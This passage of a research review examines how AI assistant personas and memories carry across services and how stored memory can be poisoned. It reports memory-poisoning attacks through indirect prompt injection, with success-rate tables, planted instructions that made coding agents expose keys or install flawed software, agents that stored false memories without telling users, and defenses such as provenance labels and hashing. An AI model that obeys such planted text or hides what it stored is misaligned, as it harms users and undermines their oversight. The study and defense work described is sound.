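An imported persona can be written into standing instructions or exist only in past conversations. After a fault in a real system, Fraile Navarro (2026) compared two similar arrangements in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

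Paul was a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Its software woke it regularly with an automated check called a heartbeat. In February 2026, after a series of these checks, the agent answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated checks had caused the error, but they caused no failures in 46 attempts as long as the persona stayed in the system prompt.

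The actual cause was in the software. It put Paul's description in the system prompt when a session started and left it out when the session resumed. The conversation history was intact, so the model could still read everything it had said as Paul. Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately:

| Persona in the system prompt | What came before the test message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | No failures in 20 sessions |
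| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | Failures in 37 of 40 sessions |
| On the first turn only | A conversation with a person, rich in details about Paul | The agent never treated Paul as someone else in 20 sessions |
| Restored for the test message | A heartbeat without the persona | The persona returned in all 10 sessions |

A failure was treating Paul as a third party, not recognizing that the user was in contact, or leaking the software's internal status code into the reply. In all ten sessions with only one heartbeat, that heartbeat caused at least one of these failures.

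More worryingly, the change could be invisible. When the test message didn't mention Paul by name, the agent seemed normal in all ten sessions, yet it said it was Claude in every one when asked directly. Only 1 of the 18 agents that had apparently recovered after a user's correction still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 whose persona had stayed in place. Fraile Navarro refined the scoring scheme for the last two figures after the people and models scoring the replies disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar gap, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

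The study covers one model and one software setup. A large system prompt from the underlying coding tool remained when Paul's description disappeared, so the agent may have taken its identity partly from that prompt. The heartbeats were automatic, but they also differed from the human conversation in content.

If the result carries over to commercial assistants, how well an imported persona holds should depend heavily on where it is stored. A description in custom instructions or a project's instructions should hold fairly well, because the model receives it with every message. A character that exists only in old chats should mostly not appear. It could come back when the user reopens a long conversation with it, as in the third row of the table, and fade once the subject becomes impersonal.

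A persona that weakens refusals is also riskier in standing instructions. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' dialogues, the personas were least safe at the start and became safer over many rounds. Each new chat starts over with the persona at full strength, and most chats end well before 100 rounds.

An archive can bring over some of the old assistant's manner even without a named character. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Two copies of the same model tended to settle into a recognizable style. When different models debated, they shifted toward each other's styles, but unequally. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly and changed little, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. An archive can't respond as a debate partner would, so its influence may be weaker. Still, the result suggests that the same archive could noticeably change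 one company's assistant and barely affect another's.

### Companions that people have moved

People carry characters between services, and the best-documented reason is the retirement of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, brought the older model back after users protested, and retired it on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) had announced that date about two weeks earlier. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep the model.

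Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied relationships with general-purpose chatbots through Reddit discussions, a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. They list moving to another platform as one way people try to preserve a companion after a model update. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* reported that many were choosing Claude. One self-described couple had moved there after GPT-4o's first removal cut off a conversation with a companion called Rowan, and then taught others to do the same.

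In *Rob and Lani's Companion / ChatGPT Migration Guide v1.8*, a user called Rob (SuddenFrosting951) described moving a companion named Lani to Claude after considering Grok and Gemini. Rob found the move straightforward because they had kept Lani's material in organized files and had mostly avoided ChatGPT's feature for drawing on past chats. This fits the Paul experiments, where a description in standing instructions held up much better than one left in the conversation history.

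Other moves went less well. One user in *"Death" of a Chatbot* had only partly "reincarnated" a companion on Gemini. Another kept loading archives of letters and conversations into a chatbot, expecting each time that the companion would eventually break down again. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes GPT-4o users who thought a move was impossible in principle because they saw their companion as inseparable from that model.

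Users in China have also moved their AI companions. New rules on humanlike AI services took effect there on July 15, 2026, and at least two large platforms removed companions that users had created. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026) describes people exporting chat logs of more than a million characters and loading them into programs on their own computers. Such programs may lack the filters that commercial services run around their models. Other users refused to move because they believed the companion would not be the same, even with its data and memories. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) also reported on users' distress after the rules took effect.

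More users may move their characters to other services. Character.AI, a companion service with about 12 million monthly users, sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026. According to *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, users could still export their data if the service closed, but the company had not promised that their characters could continue elsewhere.

爱范儿 also explains why the data isn't enough to preserve a character. The character's behavior depends on its written description, the underlying model, the memory system that selects old text, and the service's safety rules, and a product update can change any of these. A persona file carries only the description and perhaps some memories. The new service supplies the rest, so a companion can have the right name and anecdotes and still seem like a stranger.

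A model can take on a famous persona from only a thin description. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) invoked Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's early-2023 Bing chatbot, in twelve models. One version of the experiment used Sydney's original system prompt, and another supplied only the name, relying on what the models had already learned about Sydney. Models have no such prior knowledge of a user's private companion, so its file has to supply nearly all of the persona.

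A companion can also change models without the user importing anything. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that old conversations and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions) move automatically to newer models. A different model then reads the file, even if the user hasn't changed it.

These accounts show that people move characters to new assistants, with varying results. They don't show how often this happens or how safe it is, and none of them measured whether the new assistant refused fewer harmful requests.

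### When a role changes more than style

Most uses of persona files are legitimate. Tom's Guide's *I quit ChatGPT* (2026) recommends saving a custom GPT's instructions as a file and uploading it to Claude, so that the user keeps the specialized assistant after switching. A user may want short answers, dry humor or a ship's captain for a story. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models generally followed instructions less well with a persona, but whether to use a harmless one is still the user's choice.

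A role becomes a safety matter when it changes what the model refuses, whether it tells the truth, or what it sincerely claims to be. A strong character needn't do any of these. The 17 Paul agents that kept their persona all said they were Paul and also acknowledged the underlying model. *The Assistant Axis* likewise distinguished replies in which a model took on some features of a role but still identified as an AI from replies in which the role replaced that identity. The model that claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo gave the second kind of reply. That claim would be harmless in a story that both sides understand as fiction, but it is a false answer to someone who sincerely asks what they are talking to.

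Honest users can cross this line without intending to. Some of the people in *"Death" of a Chatbot* saw cautious or generic replies as the stock model interrupting their companion. To them, a refusal is a break in character, so a persona file written to prevent such breaks could weaken refusals even though its author only wanted a consistent partner. The file would look like a character description but include one or two lines that act as rules for the assistant.

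People with AI companions also use "drift" in the opposite sense from safety researchers. When a companion becomes more like the standard assistant, its user experiences the change as a loss, but a safety researcher may see it as a return to normal. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, about 22% of the discussions about models concerned a companion's personality changing while the model version stayed the same.

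Some limits on a companion are not in its persona file. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected twelve open-source projects for companions and assistants and interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. In these projects, a limit on what the agent could do held or failed depending on whether program code or only a prompt enforced it. Code might stop an agent from messaging a user who had asked for quiet, whereas a prompt could only instruct the model not to. If the user exports the persona to another service, the code is not transferred. The new model gets the companion's personality, its account of the relationship and any limits someone wrote down, and it has to decide how much weight to give them.

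## Hostile instructions and false facts carried in memory

A stranger who wants to poison an assistant's memory usually relies on indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will read while doing a task for the user. Most prompt injections stop working when the conversation ends, but one that is saved to memory can affect chats long afterward.

### From a demonstration to real use

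In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that memory poisoning worked on ChatGPT. His Embrace The Red blog post, *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, describes how he could plant new memories through a Google document that the user brought into a chat or through an uploaded image. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from a hostile web page, and Rehberger got around this only some of the time. He could create dozens of false memories at once, or delete everything already stored.

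The false facts were deliberately absurd. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* quotes news coverage of planted memories that a user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. ChatGPT used these false memories in later conversations. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. It later stopped attackers from using memories to send a user's data elsewhere, but they could still plant memories through outside text.

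OpenAI also had a separate model do the browsing, with no access to the user's memories. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, by the security company Tenable, showed that a hostile page could get past this separation and listed no fix when it was published. Newer models are harder to attack but not immune. In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, Rehberger used an image generated by ChatGPT to get Claude Opus 4.7 to store false memories, although most well-known basic attacks no longer worked on the model. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

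In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to poison the memories of people's AI assistants. Its researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in industries that included finance, health and legal services. The companies typically hid the prompts behind buttons offering an AI summary of a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with the company's prompt already filled in.

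Most of the prompts that Microsoft published were meant to make the assistant treat the business that sent them as a "trusted source" and cite or recommend it in future. The most aggressive ones were written to store entire passages of marketing copy in the assistant's memory. All the senders were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools made the technique easy to copy.

Microsoft counted distinct prompts, not the people who received or clicked them. Its report is good evidence that companies attempt memory poisoning, but it gives no success rate. Microsoft noted that results varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several reported behaviors in its own Copilot assistant.

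Outside text can also get into memory without an attacker. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, considers a user who pastes in an email or a personal note for help with a single task. If the text contains words that sound like a request to save something, the assistant may store part of it.

### Storage, retrieval and use

A planted entry has an effect only if the assistant stores it, the software retrieves it into the context window of a later chat, and the model acts on it.

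In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the success rate of each stage. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the entry lies dormant until a later conversation. They paired 700 documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories. Of these memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances, and 200 were meant to change the actions of an agent, a model that can use tools. Each document contained hidden text designed to get the false memory stored, and a simulated user asked an ordinary question about the document.

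When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences, beliefs and personal facts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the six models, stored 64.2%. For false memories about actions, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The high rates depend on a carefully optimized attack, since a simpler attack from earlier work almost never worked on either model. They also depend on the service around the model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when it had the document format and memory tools of a Claude-style or Gemini-style assistant.

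The researchers then tested 400 of the false memories in new conversations, where the original document was gone. Half of the new requests were related to the planted memory and half were not. A separate small model chose which memories to retrieve. The overall success rate is a product:

overall rate = share stored × share of those retrieved × share of those used

The table gives the three rates in that order for the five models with published overall results.

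| Model | False preference or fact, related request | False preference or fact, unrelated request | False memory about actions, related request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% × 95.7% × 45.6% = 41% | 100% × 6% × 16.7% = 1% | 81% × 90.1% × 86.3% = 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% × 95% × 61.1% = 58% | 100% × 5% × 0% = 0% | 79% × 98.7% × 83.3% = 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% × 87.5% × 82.5% = 52% | 69% × 7.2% × 0% = 0% | 3% × 100% × 100% = 3% |
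| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% × 96.7% × 83.1% = 74% | 89% × 4.5% × 0% = 0% | 65% × 96.9% × 95.2% = 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99% × 94.9% × 73.4% = 69% | 100% × 7% × 14.3% = 1% | 83% × 97.6% × 81.5% = 66% |

GPT-5.4 stored all 100 planted memories in the middle column. The software retrieved six of them for an unrelated request and the model used one, so the overall rate was 1%. For related requests, retrieval rarely failed, and the overall rate depended mostly on storage and use. The abstract's figure of 60% to 89% is the rate of use in related agent tasks after the planted memory has reached the model.

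Some of these percentages come from very few cases. Claude's two rates of 100% in the last column describe the same three memories.

The overall rates also cover only a single later request, but a stored entry can affect many. Once GPT-5.4 had stored a false preference, a related request triggered it about 44% of the time (95.7% × 45.6%). If requests were independent, at least one of five related requests would trigger it 94% of the time. Real requests probably aren't independent, but a low rate per conversation can still add up over months.

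False facts did about as much harm as false preferences. When the planted memory included a made-up health condition, religious practice or money problem for the user, models often treated it as a real constraint and changed their advice to fit. Averaged over related and unrelated conversations, the six models used these false facts 40% of the time, close to the 41.5% for planted product preferences.

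Memories intended to leak private data were among the hardest to plant. But once such a memory was in the context window, every model acted on it more often than on any other type of planted action. The rates ranged from 44% for Claude to 67% for Gemini. Whatever stopped these models from storing a dangerous instruction was much less effective at stopping them from following one already in memory.

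Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts. These attacks had already worked in the main experiment, so the result confirms that real products are vulnerable but doesn't estimate how often such attacks usually succeed.

*MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark covering ten agents, found a similar weakness. The agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memories, but poisoned memories moved their answers toward the attacker's target 55% to 67% of the time. Memories from tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user's messages.

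### Planting a memory without the user noticing

In the sleeper experiments, an attentive user could sometimes have caught the attack, because when Claude stored a planted memory, it typically began its reply by saying it had saved one. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and later behaved as the attacker wanted.

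The researchers tested personal agents, which run continuously and can read a user's email and files. Each test had an inbox with one hostile email among harmless ones, and a question in a later session to check whether the false memory had persisted. The attacker could send only one email and never saw the agent's response. The researchers trained a model to write the hostile emails using a simulated agent, then tested it on 56 cases not used in training.

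In background mode the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, and in foreground mode the user asked it to.

| Model | Stored, background | Full success, background | Stored, foreground | Full success, foreground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
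| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |

The foreground rates are lower mainly because agents are more likely to mention the memory when talking to the user. MiniMax-M2.5 usually revealed the attack by explaining its reasoning in the reply.

These rates are high partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the cases. They started with 200 candidates, inserted each false memory directly into an agent running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed its behavior. This made the use stage almost certain to succeed. If the 92 rejected memories had always failed, GPT-5.4's background rate across all 200 candidates would be about 47% instead of 87.5%.

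The attacker's skill also mattered a lot. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored nothing from any of the five kinds of hand-written hostile email the researchers tried for comparison.

In another test, the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The attack's full success rate against GPT-5.4 running in the agent OpenClaw fell from 75% to under 2%, because the agent almost always disclosed something. It still stored the false memory in 68% of cases, so the user would have had to read the report and delete the entry.

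### Instructions already in an agent's files

Many coding agents keep their memory in text files that the user can read and edit. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) put a hostile instruction directly into such files and then gave the agent a normal task. Of all the experiments on memory poisoning, it is the closest to an import. The researchers inserted the instruction themselves because their early attempts to make the agents write hostile text into the files had not worked reliably. Users can also add such text themselves by copying a memory file from a public website, where people often share them, and they then adopt every instruction in it.

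The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. One instruction was meant to make the agent expose a private security key, another to make it install software with known flaws, and the third to make it recommend a particular credit card. The first three columns show how often the agent carried out each instruction in ten trials. The last column shows how often the instruction was still in memory after three sessions in a row, averaged over the three instructions.

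| Model | Exposed the key | Installed flawed software | Recommended the card | Instruction still in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73% |

The figures are rough because each cell had only ten trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 80% of these trials but in 60% of the first sessions of a longer test with the same set-up.

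The stronger models refused the plainly malicious instruction but often followed ones that looked like normal project settings or preferences. GPT-5.2's 0% for the flawed software is misleading because the model accepted the instruction as legitimate, even though it didn't run the installation. In one example, it moved the instruction to the most trusted file in the workspace.

Opus 4.7 never followed the key or credit card instructions, but it left planted text in place more often than any other model. It typically ignored the credit card rule, warned the user about it, and asked whether to delete it. That is reasonable for an agent that shouldn't edit a user's files without permission, but a weaker model that reads the same file later may follow the rule.

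A planted instruction can also create its own supporting evidence. Haiku exposed the key 60% of the time in the first session and 100% of the time in a later one. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to code the agent wrote in the first session, which made the same code look normal afterward. This resembles in-context learning from bad examples, except that the agent produced the example itself.

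The storage stage is sometimes easier to get past. Zhang and colleagues got agents to write false memories into files, probably because they had trained a model specifically to write the emails.

The effect of altered memory also depends on how much authority the service gives it. Researchers at Cisco altered memory files in Claude Code, and the agent then presented insecure programming practices as good ones. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from Claude Code's system prompt, where they had carried the same authority as the model's core instructions.

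### When existing memories protect the user

Legitimate memories can sometimes crowd out a planted one. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested this in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using an agent that answers questions about hospital records and shares one memory among all its users. The attacker tried to make the agent return one patient's data when asked about another.

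The attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B when the memory was empty. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient in question, the rates fell to 6.7% and 0%.

The two models seem to have resisted at different stages. For GPT-4o-mini, legitimate memories filled most of the three places available for each question, so the planted ones reached the model only about a quarter of the time. Llama received the planted text almost every time but followed the correct examples beside it.

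The protection weakened when the software retrieved more memories. With ten memories per question instead of three, the attack succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found more generally that storing and retrieving more helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

Sunil and colleagues used a single pair of patients and two small, older models, so the exact rates won't carry over to other systems. Pulipaka and colleagues found much less protection from existing memories, which made little difference to whether most models stored a false one. But for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate memory manager, the storage rate for false preferences and facts rose from 19% to 39%. Ordinary memories didn't keep the planted ones from being retrieved either. In a pool of 40 to 60 memories, a search for the five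 most relevant still returned the planted memory for at least 90% of related requests.

The content of the legitimate memories probably explains much of the difference. Sunil's agent had correct entries about the same patient, which competed directly with the false one, whereas a user's memories about recipes and holidays don't compete with a false entry about which bank to trust. A long imported file of legitimate memories therefore offers little protection against a planted entry unless some of them cover the same subject.

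### How a planted entry could reach a second service

Nobody appears to have published a case in which a planted entry moved from one commercial assistant to another through an import tool. This possibility is an inference, but each step is plausible.

Suppose a web page has caused a person's old assistant to store a false memory that the person prefers a certain investment company. The person switches to Claude and uses Anthropic's export prompt, which, as Willison recorded, tells the old assistant not to summarize or omit entries. The planted preference therefore appears in the list beside the real ones. Its wording need not look hostile, and unless the old service recorded where the entry came from, nothing connects it to the web page. The user then pastes the list into Claude, so Claude receives the entry from the user.

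Importing memories could bypass the stage at which some models are strongest, which is deciding what to store. In the sleeper experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored so few of the false memories about actions that the attack succeeded only 3% of the time overall. When the researchers put such memories directly into its memory, the software retrieved 94% of them for related tasks and Claude acted on 60% of those it received, for a combined rate of about 56%. If a less careful assistant stored the false memory and an import copied it across, the rate for Claude could be much closer to 56% than to 3%.

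An import adds stages that can stop a planted entry. The old assistant may leave it out of the list, the new one may reject it, or the user may notice it. If half of the planted entries got through (an invented figure), the 56% would become 28%.

How often a planted memory gets stored may depend heavily on the model that extracts the entries. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five small models acting as memory managers, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the planted memory 24% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stored it 64% of the time. Rewriting entries doesn't reliably filter out false memories either. A different paper also called *MemPoison* (2026), on bypassing selective memory, found that an attacker can write a false memory to resemble what memory systems are designed to keep, so that it survives selection and rewriting.

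An entry that did nothing in the old service might also take effect in the new one. In the *Bad Memory* tests, Opus 4.7 never followed the credit card rule, while GPT-5.5 followed it at least 90% of the time. A person who moved from a resistant model to a susceptible one would not have seen any odd recommendations earlier that could make them suspicious.

Importing raw history carries a slightly different risk, because it can bring over the original text of an attack. Gemini's archive import leaves out uploaded files, so a hostile document that the user once attached would not be imported. But an email pasted into the chat is part of the conversation's text, so it would be imported in full, including any hidden instructions. If Gemini later retrieved that passage, the attack might work on it even if it had failed on the old assistant.

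Planted entries could also spread between a person's accounts. Anthropic offers memory imports on its personal, Team and Enterprise plans, so an entry from someone's private ChatGPT account could end up in the assistant they use at work. Claude also lets users export their memory as a backup or to move it elsewhere. If a user deletes a bad entry from their account, it stays in any copy they saved earlier, and importing that copy would bring it back.

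Some users also store jailbreak text in their own memory deliberately, hoping that it will weaken the assistant's refusals in every later chat.

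## Screening a file on import while keeping it useful

Good screening lets through details about the user's job, current projects and harmless preferences, so people don't feel trapped with the service they already use. Refusing every imported file would be safest, but everyone who switches assistants would then have to start from nothing.

### What the law lets people take with them

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass it to another company, according to the compliance company Legiscope. The first company may have to send the data directly where technically feasible. The right covers only automated processing based on the person's consent or on a contract.

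It also must not harm other people's rights, as ComplyDog points out. That could affect memories that identify someone other than the user, although Legiscope says records mentioning other people aren't automatically excluded.

The main interpretation of the difficult word "provided" comes from *Guidelines on the right to data portability*, which the Article 29 Working Party, a European advisory body, issued in 2016 and revised in 2017. According to Secure Privacy's summary, the right covers what a person submits and what a company observes as they use the service, but not what the company derives or infers from it. A credit score is a typical example of inferred data.

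How this applies to an assistant's memories is unsettled. If a user says "I'm a vegetarian" and the assistant stores "User is a vegetarian", the information came from the user but the sentence came from the model. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had created nearly all the memories they examined without an explicit request, but had based most of them directly on what the user had said. Almost all memories might fall outside Article 20 if the test is who decided to write the entry, but most would fall inside if the test is where the information came from. An entry such as "User gets anxious about money", pieced together from several chats, is much closer to inferred data on either test.

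The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which promotes data portability, would also leave out inferred data. DTI's *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) puts users' prompts at the core of portability and describes the assistant's replies as important too. If the law took this approach, people would have a firm right to their raw history and a weaker one to the assistant's notes about them. Raw history is also the form most likely to carry over bad examples.

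In practice, the import prompts bypass the question, because the old assistant usually answers them. Article 20 also places its duties on the company the user is leaving, so it doesn't stop the new company from screening the file it receives.

### Measuring what survives

A screening test that counts only prevented harm will favor deleting everything. To guard against this, Pulipaka and colleagues' PersistBench benchmark includes 100 cases in which a good answer depends on the user's memories. Nine need a single fact, 65 need several facts, 13 need the model to reason from one memory to another, and 13 include similar but irrelevant memories as distractions. A model fails a case if it doesn't use all the relevant memories.

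Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2% of the useful-memory cases, and the median failure rate for all 18 models was 16.5%. GPT-5.2, which had the lowest failure rates on the benchmark's two harm tests, failed 23%. GPT-4o rarely let unrelated memories intrude, but it failed 53% of the useful-memory cases, so it may sometimes have avoided intrusions only because it wasn't using memory at all.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried filtering the memories before the model received them. One filter passed on only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question, and another used a separate model to choose the memories. The table gives average failure rates.

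| Filter | Unrelated memory intrudes | Sycophancy | Useful memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50% | 88% | about 20% |
| Strict similarity threshold | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| A model chooses | 31% | almost unchanged | 27% |

The strict filter prevented most of the harm by making memory nearly useless. These filters ran on each question separately, so a memory they blocked for one question could still help with the next. An import filter runs only once, so any useful fact it rejects is missing from every later chat.

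*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* measured a different loss, from one model reading what another has written. The researchers created 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and used random codes as answers, so a model couldn't guess them from its training. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each turned the histories into free-form notes and into records with fixed fields such as "project, deadline, value". Each model then answered questions from its own memory and from the other's.

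| Format | Model answering | Accuracy with its own memory | Accuracy with the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The study's main measure is the share of performance that the new model keeps:

retained performance = (accuracy with inherited memory − chance) ÷ (accuracy with own memory − chance)

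Chance performance is practically zero here, so by these averages Qwen kept about 72% of its performance when it inherited Llama's notes. With Qwen's notes, Llama reached about 126% of its performance with its own, because Qwen wrote better notes. Averaging the two directions would show almost no effect and hide Qwen's loss. Someone who switches to a stronger assistant may therefore still be limited by the weaker one's notes.

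Fixed records transferred almost perfectly, but the researchers had designed the fields around the kinds of events the questions covered, and real memories are messier. With the full text of the history, Llama answered 71% of the questions correctly and Qwen 91%, far more than either did with notes. Both models are small, and the test measured only factual recall, not tone or refusals.

### Removing role markers and splitting up conversations

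The simplest screening step is to remove role markers, the tags that label each message's speaker. If they stay in an imported file, the model could mistake part of an old chat for a live message. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites an experiment in which forged role tags inside a tool's output raised an attack's success rate from about 5% to 32%. The paper's own check caught all 60 forged tags in a test, with no false alarms on 60 genuine records.

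This step is easy and worth taking, but it doesn't change the style of the text, and Ye and colleagues' gardening conversation showed that a model can recognize its own kind of writing without any tags. The main drawback is that the importer has to record the speaker some other way, or nobody will be able to tell the user's words from the old assistant's. The step may also garble the chats of people who build chatbots and have pasted in such tags as examples.

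Turning the conversations into separate entries goes much further, because it breaks up a long run of bad answers and removes most of the old assistant's manner. But it can also turn one impatient remark into a general rule, as Liang and colleagues found, or keep a user's mistaken belief and lose the assistant's objection.

It also loses a lot of information. In the portability study, about 80% of the notes' shortfall in accuracy came from the model writing them, and only about 6% from searching them. An importer could reduce the loss by keeping the circumstances in the entry. "Asked not to confirm each deletion while clearing out old drafts" is longer than "Dislikes confirmation requests", but much harder to misapply.

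### Separating facts from instructions

Once the file is split into entries, the importer can treat a fact such as "lives in Leeds" differently from a rule such as "never add warnings". Some memory software already labels entries roughly this way. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) includes an extraction prompt, adapted from Mem0, that tells a model to label each entry as a fact, preference, intention, rule or "other". The model is told to use only user and assistant messages and to return at most 16 entries.

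An importer could use these labels to hold every rule for review and let ordinary facts through. That should stop the most obvious standing instructions, including those a stranger has planted.

But the same prompt requires every entry to be a short declarative statement in English. An order to recommend a certain bank could easily become "User prefers this bank", which looks like a harmless preference. A label also doesn't help when facts make a harmful request look justified, because they would be correctly labeled as facts. And a person who chats in Polish would get a translation of what they said, which loses some nuance.

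Detecting instructions by their wording also produces many false alarms. Giovanny and colleagues tested four older defenses against prompt injection on ordinary sessions, and each raised false alarms in 35% to 50% of them. A crude filter that refused anything resembling an override did worse, disrupting 33% to 100% of harmless turns. A model acting as a guard raised false alarms on only 4.5% of harmless turns that contained instruction-like language, but it missed more than half of the attack turns.

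These tests used live conversations, so the rates for memory entries may differ. But "always use metric units" and "always recommend this bank" have the same grammar, so an importer that filters by grammar alone will either keep both or remove both.

### Recording where each entry came from

A sentence's source can help show whether to trust it when its wording doesn't. The same sentence about a bank deserves more trust if the user typed it than if it came from a web page.

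*MEMOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system designed around this idea. MemOS stores each memory with a header that gives its date, type and origin, such as user input, a model's inference or an outside source. The header can also hold access rules, an expiry date, sensitivity labels and a history of changes. A component called MemLoader automatically fills in the provenance, labels and status of memories imported from another system.

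That automatic filling is a weakness because if the old service didn't record that a preference came from a web page, MemLoader can't find out. At most, it can accurately write something like "pasted by the user on December 5, said to come from ChatGPT, original source unknown". That label is still useful because the user can later find and delete everything from one import, and the new assistant can treat the entry more cautiously than something the user has told it directly. Li and colleagues tested MemOS mainly on answering questions about long conversations, so the paper doesn't show how well the system's provenance labels prevent harm.

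A provenance label is also easy to fake unless something protects it. The usual protection starts with a hash, a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if any character changes. Giovanny and colleagues stored a hash of the conversation after each turn and compared it with a newly computed hash before the next turn. The check caught all 126 altered histories on each of two models and gave no false alarms in 600 unaltered sessions.

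They also simulated passing memory from one agent to another, which is closer to an import. The check caught all 40 cases of tampering, whether in transit or after arrival, and flagged no clean transfers. With the check, the median reply took about 12% longer on one model and 14% longer on another, missing the target of under 5%. An importer needs to check a file only once, so the delay would hardly matter for imports.

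A bigger obstacle is that an attacker who can replace the hash can defeat the check. When the researchers let the attacker compute a new hash for the altered history, the check caught none of 20 attacks. A user who pastes text from a clipboard could do the same. To prove that a file is unaltered, the old service would have to sign it with a secret key, and neither Anthropic's nor Google's import instructions mention signatures.

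Signatures would also cause problems for honest users. Anthropic invites people to leave sensitive information out of their export, but if the whole file were signed, those deletions would look like tampering. Signing each entry separately would let users delete entries but not reword them, which seems a reasonable compromise.

### Why an unaltered record can still be harmful

A valid signature shows only that the text is what the old service stored. Giovanny and colleagues state this as a formal result. A hash depends on the characters in a text, not on whether the text is true, so a service can correctly store and sign a false statement. If a web page planted a preference in ChatGPT's memory and the user later exported it, the export would pass every integrity check, as would a transcript of bad advice that the old assistant really gave.

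Checking where each piece came from doesn't solve this either. In 120 sessions, Giovanny and colleagues split a false claim into fragments that each looked harmless, or supported it with forged reasoning. None of their checks flagged either attack. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted the split claim in about 20% of turns with three fragments and 34% with ten, but never accepted the claim supported by forged reasoning. An importer that examines entries one at a time has the same weakness, because several entries that each look harmless can together give a false picture of the user.

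### Finding a bad memory and repairing it

An importer that detects a wrong or outdated entry still needs the right value, which can be much harder to get. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures detecting the error and finding the right value separately. Each test covers a year in the life of an invented person, with emails, calendar entries and other records. A model derives 48 memories from these records. Most are simple facts, such as an employer, but six depend on the person's own definitions. "Important contacts", for example, might mean anyone the person has met at least a certain number of times in recent weeks.

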